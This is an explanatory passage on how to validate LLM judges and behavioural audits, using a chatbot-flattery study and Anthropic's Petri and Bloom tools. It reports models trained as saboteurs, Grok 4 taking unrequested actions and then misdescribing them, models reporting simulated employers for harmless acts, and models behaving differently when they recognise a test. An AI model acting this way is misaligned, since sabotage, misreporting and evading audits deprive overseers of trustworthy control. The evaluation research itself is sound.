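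A low flag rate is reassuring only if the judge can detect the fault. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges checking AI agents that handle transactions caught only about 18 to 22 percent of the fault patterns. At that sensitivity, a flag rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate between 29 and 56 percent, depending on specificity. This range is only a rough illustration, because the researchers measured sensitivity by fault pattern and the flag rate by conversation turn.

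The paper also argues that a flag rate of zero can't set an upper limit on the true rate without human data. That is right if the judge's sensitivity is unknown and could be zero. If the evaluator knew the sensitivity was 0.20, zero flags in 200 answers would put the upper 95 percent limit on the true rate at about 7.5 percent.

### When people disagree too

Human raters also disagree, so one could question whether their labels should overrule a judge's. Kappa between clinicians was only 0.32, even after they had discussed every difference of more than one point and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve. However, kappa can be low when most marks are near the top of the scale, and on another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, the clinicians agreed slightly better than the judges (0.55 to 0.50). Williams and colleagues acknowledge that medicine often lacks an objective standard, so a judge that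 disagrees with clinicians may be closer to the correct answer.

The objection does identify a limit of the correction, which treats the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements. Suppose 10 percent of answers really are flattering, and people correctly label 90 percent of those but also wrongly label 5 percent of the others as flattering. They would then call 13.5 percent of all answers flattering. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 against the truth, and its mistakes are independent of theirs, its sensitivity against the human labels is only 0.55. The correction returns the 13.5 percent that people would have reported, not the true 10 percent.

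Human errors distort the comparison less if they are equally common in both conditions. With the rates above, they would shrink a true difference of 10 points to 8.5 and leave a true difference of zero unchanged. But if people also mistake warmth for flattery, the comparison will again show a false effect. The raters shouldn't know which condition produced an answer, and they should also label some pairs of answers that give the same advice in warm and neutral tones.

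Splitting the definition also helps. Whether an answer endorses a false claim about paint is a factual question that an experienced painter could check. Whether praise is excessive depends more on taste, so several people should label those answers, and the evaluator should report how many chose each label. A claim such as "most raters found the praise excessive" can be true even if there is no more precise standard for excess. Even where people disagree, a judge that gives the same scores on repeated runs can't replace their labels.

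### How developers check the judges in behavioural audits

Developers use LLM judges to support claims about a model's behaviour. Anthropic has used its open-source tool Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an auditor model simulates users and tools, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy.

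Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial with 14 models and 111 scenarios. Five models from three developers served as both auditors and judges. All five judges scored each of the 555 transcripts for every tested model, which produced 2,775 scores per model. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

The judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even though the rubric told them not to. Anthropic informally observed that they did this less often when the form had extra categories, such as "disappointing behavior", for other things they had noticed. A flattery rubric could similarly include a category for warm but accurate answers. Anthropic also advises users to check the judge against a small set of human-reviewed transcripts.

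Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has three judges from different developers score each transcript, but reports no comparison of their scores with human labels. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, Anthropic validated Bloom, another of its audit tools, by comparing 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with those labels.

Forty transcripts are useful for rejecting poor judges but too few to measure a good one precisely. A correlation of 0.80 would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.65 to 0.89, and the best score among 11 judges tends to overstate the winner's quality. The transcripts also covered several behaviours, so there were even fewer for each one. The correction also needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which a correlation doesn't provide.

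Another way to validate an audit is to run it on models with known behaviour. Rubinlake describes a test in which Anthropic prompted models to show ten different quirks and compared them with ordinary models. Bloom separated the two groups for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one, so the audit may have been right.

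In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit on models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. This tests the whole audit, including the scenarios and the human reviewer, but on only five models. The results are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 percent and a false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent. Open sabotage is probably also easier to recognise than a slight increase in flattery.

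### From the stored answers to the chatbot

Even perfect labels would describe only the stored answers. If nobody selected those answers for their content, they can be used to estimate how often the chatbot flatters users on these questions. With 200 answers and a true rate of 9.3 percent, the standard error from sampling alone would be about 2 percentage points.

One answer per question also can't show how the flattery is distributed. The chatbot may flatter the user every time on 9 percent of the questions, or 9 percent of the time on every question. Ten fresh answers per question would distinguish these cases and show whether the stored set was unusual.

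The measured rate of flattery depends on which questions the evaluator chose. If most come from users who are hoping for a particular answer, the chatbot has more opportunities to flatter than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic similarly warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out the behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary, and recommends comparing models with one another instead.

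Small changes to a scenario can also affect scores. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer unrequested actions. Staff who read the transcripts thought this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave were less obvious and some models missed them. Even if a judge scored every transcript correctly, the lower scores wouldn't show that the models had become more restrained.

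The evaluator can attribute the flattery to the instruction only if everything else about the generation is the same. If the plain answers date from June and the supportive ones from August, an update to the chatbot could explain the difference. A script should ask each question under both conditions, in random order and with the same model version and settings. If the new system prompt also asks for shorter answers, the evaluator also needs to test a prompt with only that request. Otherwise the experiment shows the effect of the whole prompt, not of the supportive sentence alone.

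The last row of the table concerns other prompts. An effect found on 200 household questions may not appear when users ask about essays or business plans, and it may depend on the exact wording of the instruction. The evaluator should test new topics and several wordings that were not used to develop the rubric. Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios because a wider range makes unexpected behaviour easier to find.

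### What a transcript leaves open about intent

If everything in the table holds, the evaluator can say that the instruction makes the chatbot flatter users more often, but not that the chatbot wants to please them. When it calls skipping the second coat a great idea, it may be following the instruction too literally, or it may have learned something false about paint. The transcript could look the same in either case. A written explanation from the chatbot isn't conclusive, because models can leave out what influenced them, as the judges in the label experiments left out the labels.

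Claims about deception have the same problem. In Petri 2.0's tests, Grok 4 repeatedly took actions that nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. A judge can tell from a log of the model's actions that a description was false, but not always whether the model was concealing the action or had misinterpreted its own log. Using five judges instead of one adds no information about that.

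Changing the situation a model faces can rule out some explanations of its behaviour. In the first Petri trial, some models reported their simulated employers for wrongdoing, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic concluded that the models were responding partly to the structure of the story, whereas a single transcript of a model reporting its employer might have suggested moral concern.

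A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic used more realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor, and saw a median reduction of 47.3 percent in how often Claude models said they were being tested. It expects that these changes also reduced unspoken recognition somewhat, but has no firm evidence of how much. A transcript in which a model behaves well may therefore show only how it acts when it suspects an audit.

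For the fence question, the evaluator could tell the chatbot in some conversations that the user hopes to apply only one coat and in others that the user is happy to apply two. The remaining conversations would not mention the user's preference. Suppose the chatbot recommends a single coat to 60 percent of users who hope for one and to 10 percent of those who express no preference. A false belief about paint can't explain that gap, because the facts about paint are the same in every conversation. The evaluator can then claim that the chatbot's advice shifts towards what the user hopes to hear, without assuming anything about what the chatbot wants.
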